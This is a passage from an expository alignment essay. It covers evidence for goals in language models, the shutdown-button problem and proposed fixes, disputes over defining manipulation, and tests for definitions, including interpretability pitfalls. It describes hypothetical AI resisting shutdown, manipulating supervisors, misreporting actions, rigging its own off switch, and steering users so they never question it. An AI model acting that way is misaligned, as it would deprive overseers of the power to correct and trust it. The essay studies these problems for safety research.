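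The purpose of an investigation often settles much of how to describe an agent and its goals. For example, people who want to know whether an AI is trying to gain money or computing power have already chosen the variables. Once they also decide what counts as the AI, they can ask the factual question of whether it would act differently if its actions no longer brought in money. But deciding what counts as the AI could be hard when a company runs thousands of copies of a model that share notes. The group might consistently pursue something that no single copy pursues for long enough for anyone to notice.

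### Looking for preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave the models pairs of outcomes and told them to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ, so that

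P(choosing x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value. For instance, if x has an average utility one point higher than y and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences and contradicted themselves less. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including disturbing ones in which an AI values itself above people. They also altered one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios.

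The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the models rank outcomes consistently, but a consistent ranking need not be a goal. A model that scored each description by how pleasant it sounds, or how much a typical reader would approve, would also have perfectly transitive preferences. The format of the questions matters too. Because the researchers averaged over both orders, a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the outcomes. The models also couldn't reply that they had no preference, so a slight tendency in their wording could look like a value.

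Richens and colleagues see current systems as less rational. They avoid the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage partly because, according to research they cite, current agents don't satisfy them. The two claims are compatible if models can rank short descriptions consistently but don't act consistently over a long task. For example, a model might rank honesty highly and still misreport its actions when a task goes badly.

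Behaviour during a task is therefore better evidence of a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people differ in what they choose to work on in a learning task. If that is true more widely, observers can't safely infer a model's goal by imagining what they would want in its place.

Researchers could apply Kenton's test directly to language models, because a model with frozen weights can still be told that the effects of its actions have changed. The coding models that Gui studied kept searching a project's history for a later fix when there was none. But they hadn't been told this, so their persistence doesn't show whether they were pursuing the answer or repeating a habit. Researchers could improve on Gui's experiment by truthfully telling half of the models that the history contains no fix. A model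 that then stops searching was probably looking for the answer, while one that carries on probably has a habit that no longer depends on what it achieves. The two faults need different remedies, because removing one source of answers would stop the habit, but a model looking for the answer might just search elsewhere.

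## Whether corrigibility and manipulation can be defined

Developers who can't specify human values, or check which goal an AI has, might settle for an AI that lets people correct its mistakes, a property researchers call corrigibility. They might also want it to preserve people's power to choose (empowerment) or stay out of other people's affairs (respect for boundaries). Each property looks much simpler than human values as a whole, and an AI with these properties might leave people free to work out the rest. But an AI that never tampers with its off switch can still talk someone out of using it, so all three properties seem to need a definition of manipulation.

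### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied the simplest kind of correction, a button that turns the AI off. They wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and ensures that any AI it builds will obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

An obvious design is to reward the AI for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The reward for shutting down is hard to choose. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The AI can reduce that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either lowers the value of its work to 9. The table shows its average reward for each choice.

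| Reward for shutting down | Leave people alone | Discourage them from pressing | Provoke them into pressing | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Discourage |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provoke |

The AI avoids interfering with people only if the reward for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lowered the value of its work by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to about 9.78 to 10.03. A persuasive AI can interfere with little loss to its work, so its designers would have to set the reward very precisely and keep adjusting it as the AI's prospects changed.

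Even a well-intentioned AI might resist being shut down because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, many agents would expect to do more good by staying on. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that an AI that escaped control would turn itself off. Such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by doing something alarming, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

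Soares and colleagues also examined utility indifference, a technique that adjusts the reward so that if someone presses the button, the AI receives as much as it could have expected without a press. The AI then has no incentive to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey the button.

The AI can even profit by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss will earn it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects to earn 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI would expect to earn 10 without a press. Under the rule, it would also receive 10 when the arm pressed the button.

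Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an AI for manipulation would only encourage it to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never looks for such loopholes.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to meet all five requirements and adds a sixth. It also describes an agent that provably meets them but is still less corrigible than we would like, so the requirements don't fully capture the concept.

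### Gaps in preferences and ranked goals

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to avoid defining manipulation. He notes that training an AI not to resist shutdown would require a definition, because avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. He proposes instead to train an AI to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length.

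People's preferences have gaps too. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. Thornley's AI would have much larger gaps, because no improvement to a longer life would make the AI prefer it to a shorter one.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of running for one step and making 1 paperclip, and a 10% chance of running for two steps and making 3. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of running for one step and making none, and a 90% chance of running for two steps and making 2. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. But whether the AI runs for one step or two, it makes one fewer paperclip if it resists. An AI that ignores how likely each length is will therefore allow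 shutdown.

Thornley proves that, under some further assumptions, such an AI never resists shutdown when resisting puts it at a disadvantage in this way. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops a training method that gives an AI less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time. Thornley reports that the method works well on simple agents.

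This doesn't rule out manipulation. A persuasive sentence may take no more of the AI's resources than a clumsy one, in which case the proof doesn't apply. The proof also covers only the timing of shutdown, so an AI that makes paperclips could still deceive people to get more steel. Thornley deliberately aims for an AI that people can turn off, rather than one that is corrigible in every sense, and describes his proposal as a third line of defence.

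*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining gaps like these with strict priorities, in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses such priorities to rank an AI's five goals, from most to least important: to wait for a person's approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. He proves that in a single round, such an AI always waits for approval and never lies.

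Nayebi's theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires each safety margin to exceed everything at stake in later rounds. Given how he defines the margins, this is possible only if the AI cares less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before. We can therefore conclude little from it about an AI with long-term plans.

The goal of telling the truth requires only that each sentence be true. Suppose an AI wants a charity's treasurer to approve an investment. It truthfully describes three years in which similar investments did well but leaves out seven in which they lost money, and the treasurer approves. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who draws the right conclusions from what the AI tells them, which includes allowing for what it might have left out, but a real treasurer might not do this.

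### Measuring influence, power and boundaries

The researcher Max Harms has proposed a measure that does account for changes in people's values. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, explains that it compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms would penalise any difference, because he doesn't know how to separate manipulation from good advice. He admits that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

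Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, which would change their plans, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make them care more about pigs. This answers much of the objection, and Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated it. But a person who already cared about all suffering might not have known how pigs live. The stories would then change her beliefs but not her deepest values, and the AI would have to know those values to tell which of the two it was changing.

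One way to measure empowerment is to count the outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone with keys to 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If an AI gives them keys to 64 rooms, this rises to 6 bits. If the AI then persuades them to want only one room, they still have 6 bits, because they could open the other doors if they wanted to.

Jacob Cannell, who has argued for AI that maximises people's empowerment, accepts that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term power. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, he compares this to a problem parents face with their children and argues that any approach to alignment will have to deal with it. If manipulation can sometimes empower people, the goal of empowering them can't replace a definition of manipulation.

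Definitions based on boundaries have the same problem. In work such as Andrew Critch's, a boundary separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell. The inside and outside are independent once you know the state of the boundary, so anything that passes between them must go through it. An AI that respected the boundary around a person's mind would influence it only through their senses, never by altering their brain directly. But it could still manipulate them, because manipulation reaches people through their senses just as advice does.

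### A concept built on free will

Byrnes wants to define manipulation because he studies AI whose motives would be modelled on human ones. Sympathy would make the AI want people to feel good, and a concern for approval would make it follow social norms. He worries that sympathy would eventually outweigh the concern for approval, and that the AI might gradually change the norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. A reliable aversion to manipulating people could prevent this, so he looked at what people mean by "manipulation".

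He begins with how we understand other people's actions. When we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict every movement of their hand, but we can predict that they will drink. We treat the unpredictability as part of the person and explain the result by what they want. We also treat their wanting as if it had no cause. When somebody points out a cause, the choice seems less free. A hungry person who learns that a hormone from their stomach is making them want food may feel a little like a puppet.

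According to Byrnes, we think someone has manipulated us when we trace our action back to their free will instead of our own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob. If an AI talks its supervisor out of shutting it down, we think its will has replaced the supervisor's. Our ideas of empowerment, corrigibility and responsibility rely on the same tracing. We also tend to call influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't.

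But everyone's desires have causes. An AI that understood people well would trace Ahmed's and Bob's desires to their biology, upbringing and surroundings. When it considered what to tell someone, it could predict which desires would follow from each option, including silence, and every option would affect what the person wanted. Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who never wonders whether to let the rocks follow their own wishes. He expects the concept of manipulation to make less sense to an AI as its model of people improves. An aversion to manipulation would then be like a goal of conserving phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in.

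People know that choices have causes, yet many still avoid manipulating one another. Byrnes considers whether an AI could do the same. He notes that he could work at NASA even though the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but that an engineer there would plot a spacecraft's course using a different, accurate model. An AI might likewise plan its conversations using an accurate model of people that doesn't include the concept of manipulation. He adds that people who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill freely, and call it inspiration or leadership. He currently guesses that manipulation, corrigibility and related concepts have no True Names, or at least none that would help with alignment.

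The intuition behind a concept doesn't settle whether the concept has a good definition. People once thought heat was a fluid, yet temperature turned out to be measurable and useful. Byrnes accepts this point. He told a commenter that he included the discussion of free will partly to make readers doubt that a definition must exist, and that his main evidence is that the definitions people have proposed fail.

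The same commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. Under this definition, a speaker deceives a listener by telling them a falsehood or a partial truth that predictably gives them a false belief, which the listener then acts on in a way that serves the speaker. This covers Bob's lie and the charity's investment, but not an AI that changes what people want while giving them only true beliefs.

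Abram Demski's idea of "Vingean agency" has a similar gap. Under this definition, something is an agent if an observer can predict its results better than the actions that lead to them. Whether something qualifies depends on how much the observer knows, but so does the usefulness of temperature. Byrnes objects that if an AI brainwashed a person into loving paperclips, and the person then devised clever plans to make them, that person would still be an agent in this sense.

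### Why a mind might need non-manipulation

Wentworth replied to Byrnes that any general intelligence needs something like corrigibility for its own purposes. It divides large problems into smaller ones and passes them to other instances of the same problem solver. One instance could often do its own task better by taking over another. If the instances kept doing this, the system could never finish anything complicated, so a powerful AI must stop its parts from subverting one another. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this that many minds would arrive at, and that people may already use it without understanding it.

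Byrnes answered with the example of a wet sweater that he has to dry within ten minutes because he wants to look nice tonight. Only a very hot dryer would work in time, but it would shrink the sweater. The part of his mind working on the drying doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice. He thinks this is because the mind has no separate parts of that kind. Making a plan is like looking closely at one area of a large painting while keeping the rest in mind. An AI could similarly keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and reject any plan that would bother the supervisor, which many people already regard as the obvious approach.

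Wentworth thought the sweater planner was more likely to take attention away from other goals than to delete those goals. He added that people often become so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said people usually notice afterwards and learn from the mistake.

Another commenter argued that brains don't delegate work to separate modules. They said recordings of brain activity suggest that people turn most of their mind to one subgoal at a time, and that current language models mostly work the same way. But somebody else pointed out that the puzzle remains even for a mind that does one thing at a time. People plan around their future selves without working against them. For example, a person who needs to buy food might tie a string around their finger as a reminder, but they wouldn't make themselves vomit so that they would be hungrier later and buy more.

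Wentworth's reply therefore withstands the objection about modules, but he argues only that some form of non-manipulation exists. He calls the reply frustratingly non-constructive, since it gives no definition that anyone could test or build into an AI.

The parts of a mind may also need something different from each other than people need from an AI. A part working on a subgoal has a definite assignment, so it is clear when another part has interfered with it. People are still working out what they want, and they rely on others to change their minds for the better. An AI could therefore protect its parts' assignments perfectly without knowing which changes of mind a person would welcome.

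### Other ways to draw the line

An AI could distinguish counsel from manipulation by whether its influence moves a person towards or away from what they would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but the reflection may have no definite result, as with coherent extrapolated volition, and the person might not stay sane for that long. An AI that acted on the predicted result might also refuse correction now. Byrnes has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to have such an abstract goal.

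Demski would judge the process by which people change their minds instead of the result. People trust some of their future opinions more than others. Someone might defer to the opinion they will hold after studying a question, but not the one they will hold after taking heroin, even though they know they would then want more of it. Demski calls the changes that people would trust "legitimate". This term describes what people want from an AI better than "not manipulative" does, because it allows for welcome changes of mind. But Demski expects the full account of legitimacy to be complex in the same way as human values, and corrigibility was attractive because it seemed simpler than they are.

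An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a more elaborate proposal, which a commenter on Byrnes's essay tried to explain. Before acting, the AI considers every action it could take and the future version of the person that would result from each. It goes ahead only if those future selves, taken together, approve. Suppose it could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would let it fill the world with paperclips. The self who saw the advertisement would approve. Most of the others would never have seen it, but they could ask an honest AI what happened in the world where it appeared, and nearly all would hate the answer.

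The proposal gives less guidance when no outcome is clearly terrible. Suppose one experience would make a person care more about cats than dogs, and no experience would have the opposite effect. The decision then depends on how much weight to give the future selves who had that experience, and somebody has to choose the weight. The proposal also needs an AI that answers the future selves honestly.

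An AI could instead give people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well. But he wants advanced AI to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people, and he doubts that it could do this without caring whether they understood. A good teacher notices when a pupil is confused and tries a different example. This steers the pupil's beliefs, which in turn affect what the pupil wants.

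One reader suggested that the AI could try to make people understand the evidence and arguments without trying to make them accept a conclusion. This is one of the more practical suggestions, because people can often show that they understand an argument while still rejecting it. But the AI would have to choose which arguments to explain, and it could use that choice to lead people to a conclusion.

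Limiting the AI's overall impact doesn't separate good influence from bad, since a fact can change someone's life as much as a lie can. Game theory also helps little, because it usually takes people's ultimate goals as given.

The AI could also learn which kinds of influence are acceptable from people's judgements, without a formal definition. One commenter thought this would work well enough if people told a corrigible AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. For example, an AI that liked pink ponies might admit that it had been describing possible futures in ways that made ponies look good, and its user could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that an AI that really wanted ponies might arrange things so that the user never asked, or so that its honest answer sounded harmless.

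Byrnes worries that an AI could shift people's standards so gradually that each step would seem acceptable. People could guard against this by writing down their current standards and later judging the AI by them. But if their standards had changed by then, they would have to decide whether the AI had caused the change or they had good reason to make it.

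## What would show that a definition is adequate

People would find it hard to agree on what would show that a formal definition of manipulation was right. A proof can establish that one formula follows from others, but not that a formula matches what people mean by an ordinary word, because the ordinary meaning isn't a formula. Someone could write that meaning down formally and then prove the match, but they would still have to show that the new formula captured the ordinary meaning.

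### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to judge definitions without such a proof. He called the task explication, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing as turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he looked for four qualities in the new concept, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old one to serve the intended uses, exact, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state laws and connect it to theories that already work. If several candidates meet these standards, the simplest is best. For example, people began with "warm", moved on to "warmer than" and ended up with degrees of temperature.

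Someone first has to clarify which use of the word the definition should cover. A definition of truth for sentences needn't cover a "true friend". Carnap found that scientists use "confirm" to mean either that evidence makes a theory likely to be true or that it makes the theory more likely than before. If a medical test raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10%, it confirms the disease only in the second sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible rules about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap avoided this result by separating the two senses. "Goal" may also have two senses. It can mean whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, or whatever the system would still pursue if its actions had different effects.

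On Carnap's approach, no replacement for a concept is uniquely correct, and a replacement can reclassify even clear cases. Whales counted as fish until biologists reclassified them because it helped their research. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that such problems often come from vague wording and disappear once someone states them precisely.

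That is a good reply for biologists, who can still describe everything they care about in whales, but it is much less reassuring for alignment. If developers gave a powerful AI a definition of well-being that left out friendship to keep the formula simple, the AI would act on that formula. A definition of values therefore has to stay close to the original concept wherever people would mind the difference, even if that makes the definition less simple.

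### Two definitions that succeeded

Logicians in the early twentieth century wanted to define which functions a person could calculate using a method that requires following rules but no insight. They called such methods "effective" or "mechanical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that these are technical terms without their everyday meanings, so the logicians had already clarified much of what they wanted to define.

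One early candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions. In modern terms, these are the functions a program can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. They include addition, multiplication and powers. But in the 1920s, Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that grows too fast to be primitive recursive, even though anyone can calculate it by following rules, given enough time. This counterexample showed that the class was too small.

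In the 1930s, logicians proposed three broader definitions. Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, used systems of equations. Alonzo Church used rules for substituting one expression into another, and Turing used an imaginary machine that writes symbols on a tape. Logicians soon proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions. Many later definitions, including one based on flow charts, pick out those functions too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that these definitions cover every algorithm is still a scientific hypothesis.

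The agreement is impressive because the definitions look so different, but it would mean little if they all shared the same mistake. Gödel doubted Church's proposal and was convinced only by Turing's analysis of the steps a person takes when calculating on paper.

Claude Shannon took another route in 1948, when he defined entropy, the measure of uncertainty. He listed three properties that any such measure H should have. It should change smoothly as the probabilities change. For equally likely outcomes, it should rise with their number. And dividing a choice into stages shouldn't change the total. For example, suppose tomorrow has a 1/2 chance of being dry, a 1/4 chance of rain and a 1/4 chance of snow. Someone could find out all at once, or first learn whether it will be dry and then, half the time, whether the alternative is rain or snow. So

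H(½, ¼, ¼) = H(½, ½) + ½ × H(½, ½).

Shannon proved that the only formula with all three properties is H = −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. Both sides of the example equal 1.5 bits.

Shannon also proved that entropy determines what communication systems can do, which supports his definition even for someone who doubts the three properties. Suppose a noisy line flips 11% of the bits sent through it. Its capacity is 1 − H(0.11, 0.89), or about half a bit of information per transmitted bit. A suitable code can make errors as rare as people like at any rate below this capacity, but no code can do so above it. This limit applies even to codes that nobody has invented yet, so the definition holds however hard engineers optimise.

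### Six tests for values and agency

These precedents suggest six tests for a definition of values, agency or corrigibility. One is that the definition should imply the other properties people expect of the concept, which Wentworth calls the "acid test" in *Why Agent Foundations?*. A definition of corrigibility would pass if somebody proved that every agent that fits the definition obeys the off switch, builds only successors that obey the switch, and never manipulates people into not using it. Trained agents that fit the definition would also have to behave this way in situations their trainers hadn't chosen. Utility indifference failed this test because an indifferent agent has no reason to make the machines it builds obey the off switch.

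Rival definitions should also agree, as they did for computability. Researchers could rank 1,000 trained systems by each of the four definitions of agency described earlier. Nearly matching rankings would be good evidence that the definitions measure the same thing. At present, the four definitions give different answers even for a rock. Gillen and Chiang's proof connecting natural latents with condensation comes closer to showing this kind of agreement, although it covers only part of each theory.

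A definition has to classify clear cases correctly, and researchers should choose those cases before they apply it. Otherwise, its defenders can call every awkward case unclear. To test a definition of manipulation, researchers could collect conversations that people from many countries agree are or aren't manipulative. In one, a swindler might say only true things, and in another, a doctor might alarm a patient with accurate facts about smoking. A definition would pass if it counted only the swindler as manipulative. Max Harms admits that his measure would count a harmless talk about the history of philosophy as manipulation. A definition with that result fails unless we have a good reason to change our minds about the talk, as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

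Testing a definition on ordinary cases isn't enough, because a powerful optimiser also searches strange ones. If researchers check 10,000 randomly chosen plans that a definition approves and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 approved plans are bad. But if there are a billion such plans, up to 300,000 could still be bad, and an AI looking for the highest score might choose one of them. Researchers therefore have to search deliberately for counterexamples, ideally with help from AI systems as capable as the one that will use the definition. A definition would pass if years of searching turned up no plan that it rated highly and people clearly condemned. A single such plan would be enough to reject it, just as Ackermann's function was enough to show that primitive recursion doesn't cover everything computable. A theorem covering every possible plan,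 as Shannon's limit covers every possible code, would be better evidence than any search.

The definition should also keep its meaning when the ontology changes. To test this, researchers could train a network on blurry video of a simulated world and use the definition to pick out some objects. They would then retrain the network on sharp video that reveals the objects' internal parts. The definition would pass if it still picked out the same objects without new labels. De Blanc's method of translating an agent's goals fails in the corridor example because it doesn't determine which of two new squares corresponds to the old middle one.

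Natural latents do better here, but their guarantee weakens as the number of separate observations grows. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, the guarantee is poor if each roll counts as a separate observation and probably much better if the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500. So a new theory that divides the world more finely could weaken the guarantee until someone groups the pieces sensibly.

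Finally, researchers should be able to locate the concept in a real network and change the network's behaviour by editing it. A definition of "goal" would pass if they could use it to find and replace a capable agent's goal, and the agent then pursued the new goal in unfamiliar tasks. It would fail if the same method found the goal equally well in an untrained network.

### Why finding a concept in a network is weak evidence

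Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before modern neural networks, when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early answer, which is that a system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that changes in one follow changes in the other. Critics replied with "triviality arguments", which roughly hold that with enough freedom to choose the mapping, almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation.

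Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, because the algorithm and the network also have to agree after someone intervenes on them. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm would check each pair and compare the results. To test whether the network uses it, researchers first run the network on an input where both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". They then run it on another input, whose first pair doesn't match, and copy only the activity that supposedly represents that pair's result into the first run. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer in the first run should change to "no".

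To find that part of the activity, researchers usually train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's internal numbers into new variables. Most use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task.

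The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every answer must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must have enough parts to match the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. The proof relies on each layer still containing enough information to compute the algorithm's answer. An unrestricted map can compute that answer itself and then put the network into a state that produces it.

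Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks which of the two people is giving. With a flexible map, the match was 100% even in untrained models with random weights. The map also worked, but less accurately, on the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task.

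Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's fairly closely. But they sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how linear maps can mislead. Suppose a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman" but has no effect on anything else. Another direction in the model's activity controls the verb, with "are" above zero and "is" below, and its value is −0.5 for both subjects.

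A linear map can combine the two readings into one variable by drawing an axis at 45° between them. Copying that variable from the woman's sentence to the man's adds 1 to both readings, which raises the verb reading to 0.5, so the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although it never does. The researchers call such a variable a parasite feature and found examples in real models, in both grammar and two-digit addition.

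The same could happen with a concept such as "what the user wants". A model might have one direction that separates welcome requests from unwelcome ones, and an unrelated direction that makes its answers more compliant. A map that joined the two would pass the test even if information about the user's wishes never affected how compliant the model's answers were.

Even a genuine match may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several different maps can link the same network to the same simpler model. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions doesn't tell researchers where in the network each variable is, which they need to know if they hope to retarget an AI's search.

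Such experiments are still useful despite these results. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map failed on names it hadn't been trained on, so testing new cases can expose a map that has only memorised the old ones. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and limit the map's complexity in advance. The Sokoban experiments are better evidence than a fitted match alone, because Bush and colleagues first found the network's plan, then tested whether editing it changed the network's moves.

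### What would count against shared concepts

A test is useful only if some possible result would count as failure. A critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis noticed that its defenders readily agreed that many systems don't share concepts, but didn't count this against the hypothesis. The critic then asked them what they would accept as strong evidence against it.

Some of these exceptions are fair. If someone on a remote island lacks the concept of a laptop because they have never seen one, that isn't evidence against "laptop" being a natural abstraction. It would be evidence if they moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop for ten hours a day and still had no concept of one. But if defenders also excuse every mind with different senses, abilities or aims, the hypothesis will mean only that identical minds have identical concepts.

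One suggestion in the discussion was to measure how much systems' concepts differ. If natural abstractions exist, small changes in two systems' goals should lead to only small changes in their concepts. Defenders of the idea accept that a mind could manage without natural abstractions, but expect it to need vastly more computation or data.

That claim could be tested with artificial data that contains a known natural latent. Researchers would train fairly small networks of several designs on the data, then fit a simple map from each network's activity to the latent and try it on new examples. If the maps worked for the trained networks but not for untrained ones, the hypothesis would pass the test. If several networks predicted the data almost perfectly and the maps still failed, defenders could reply that the latent was there in a scrambled form, like the encrypted temperature. Developers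 still couldn't read it, though.

### How three candidates score

The scores below are judgements about the work described so far, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Test | Natural latents | Definitions of agents | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies the expected properties | Mostly: they guarantee translation between minds, under strict assumptions | Partly: some theorems link goals to influence, but not to planning | No: agents can meet the formal requirements and still be less corrigible than we want |
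| Rival definitions agree | Partly: condensation gives matching results in some cases | No: they disagree about a rock | No: some proposals forbid influence that others allow |
| Sorts clear cases correctly | Partly: temperature fits well, but the number three doesn't | Partly: a chess program that plans qualifies, but sometimes a rock does too | No: one measure discourages a harmless talk |
| Survives a search for counterexamples | Partly: the 2025 theorems stand, but critics found gaps in earlier claims | No: redescribing a rock can give it the maximum score | No: an indifferent AI can profit by having its own button pressed |
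| Keeps its meaning when the ontology changes | Partly: both models must make the same predictions and divide the world in the same way | No: the verdict can change with the choice of variables | Doubtful: manipulation may make less sense to a mind that predicts people well |
| Can be located in a real network | Barely tested: networks share some concepts, but similarity scores don't test the definition | Partly: researchers redirected a Sokoban network's plan but didn't replace its goal | Not yet: without an agreed definition, it is unclear what to look for |
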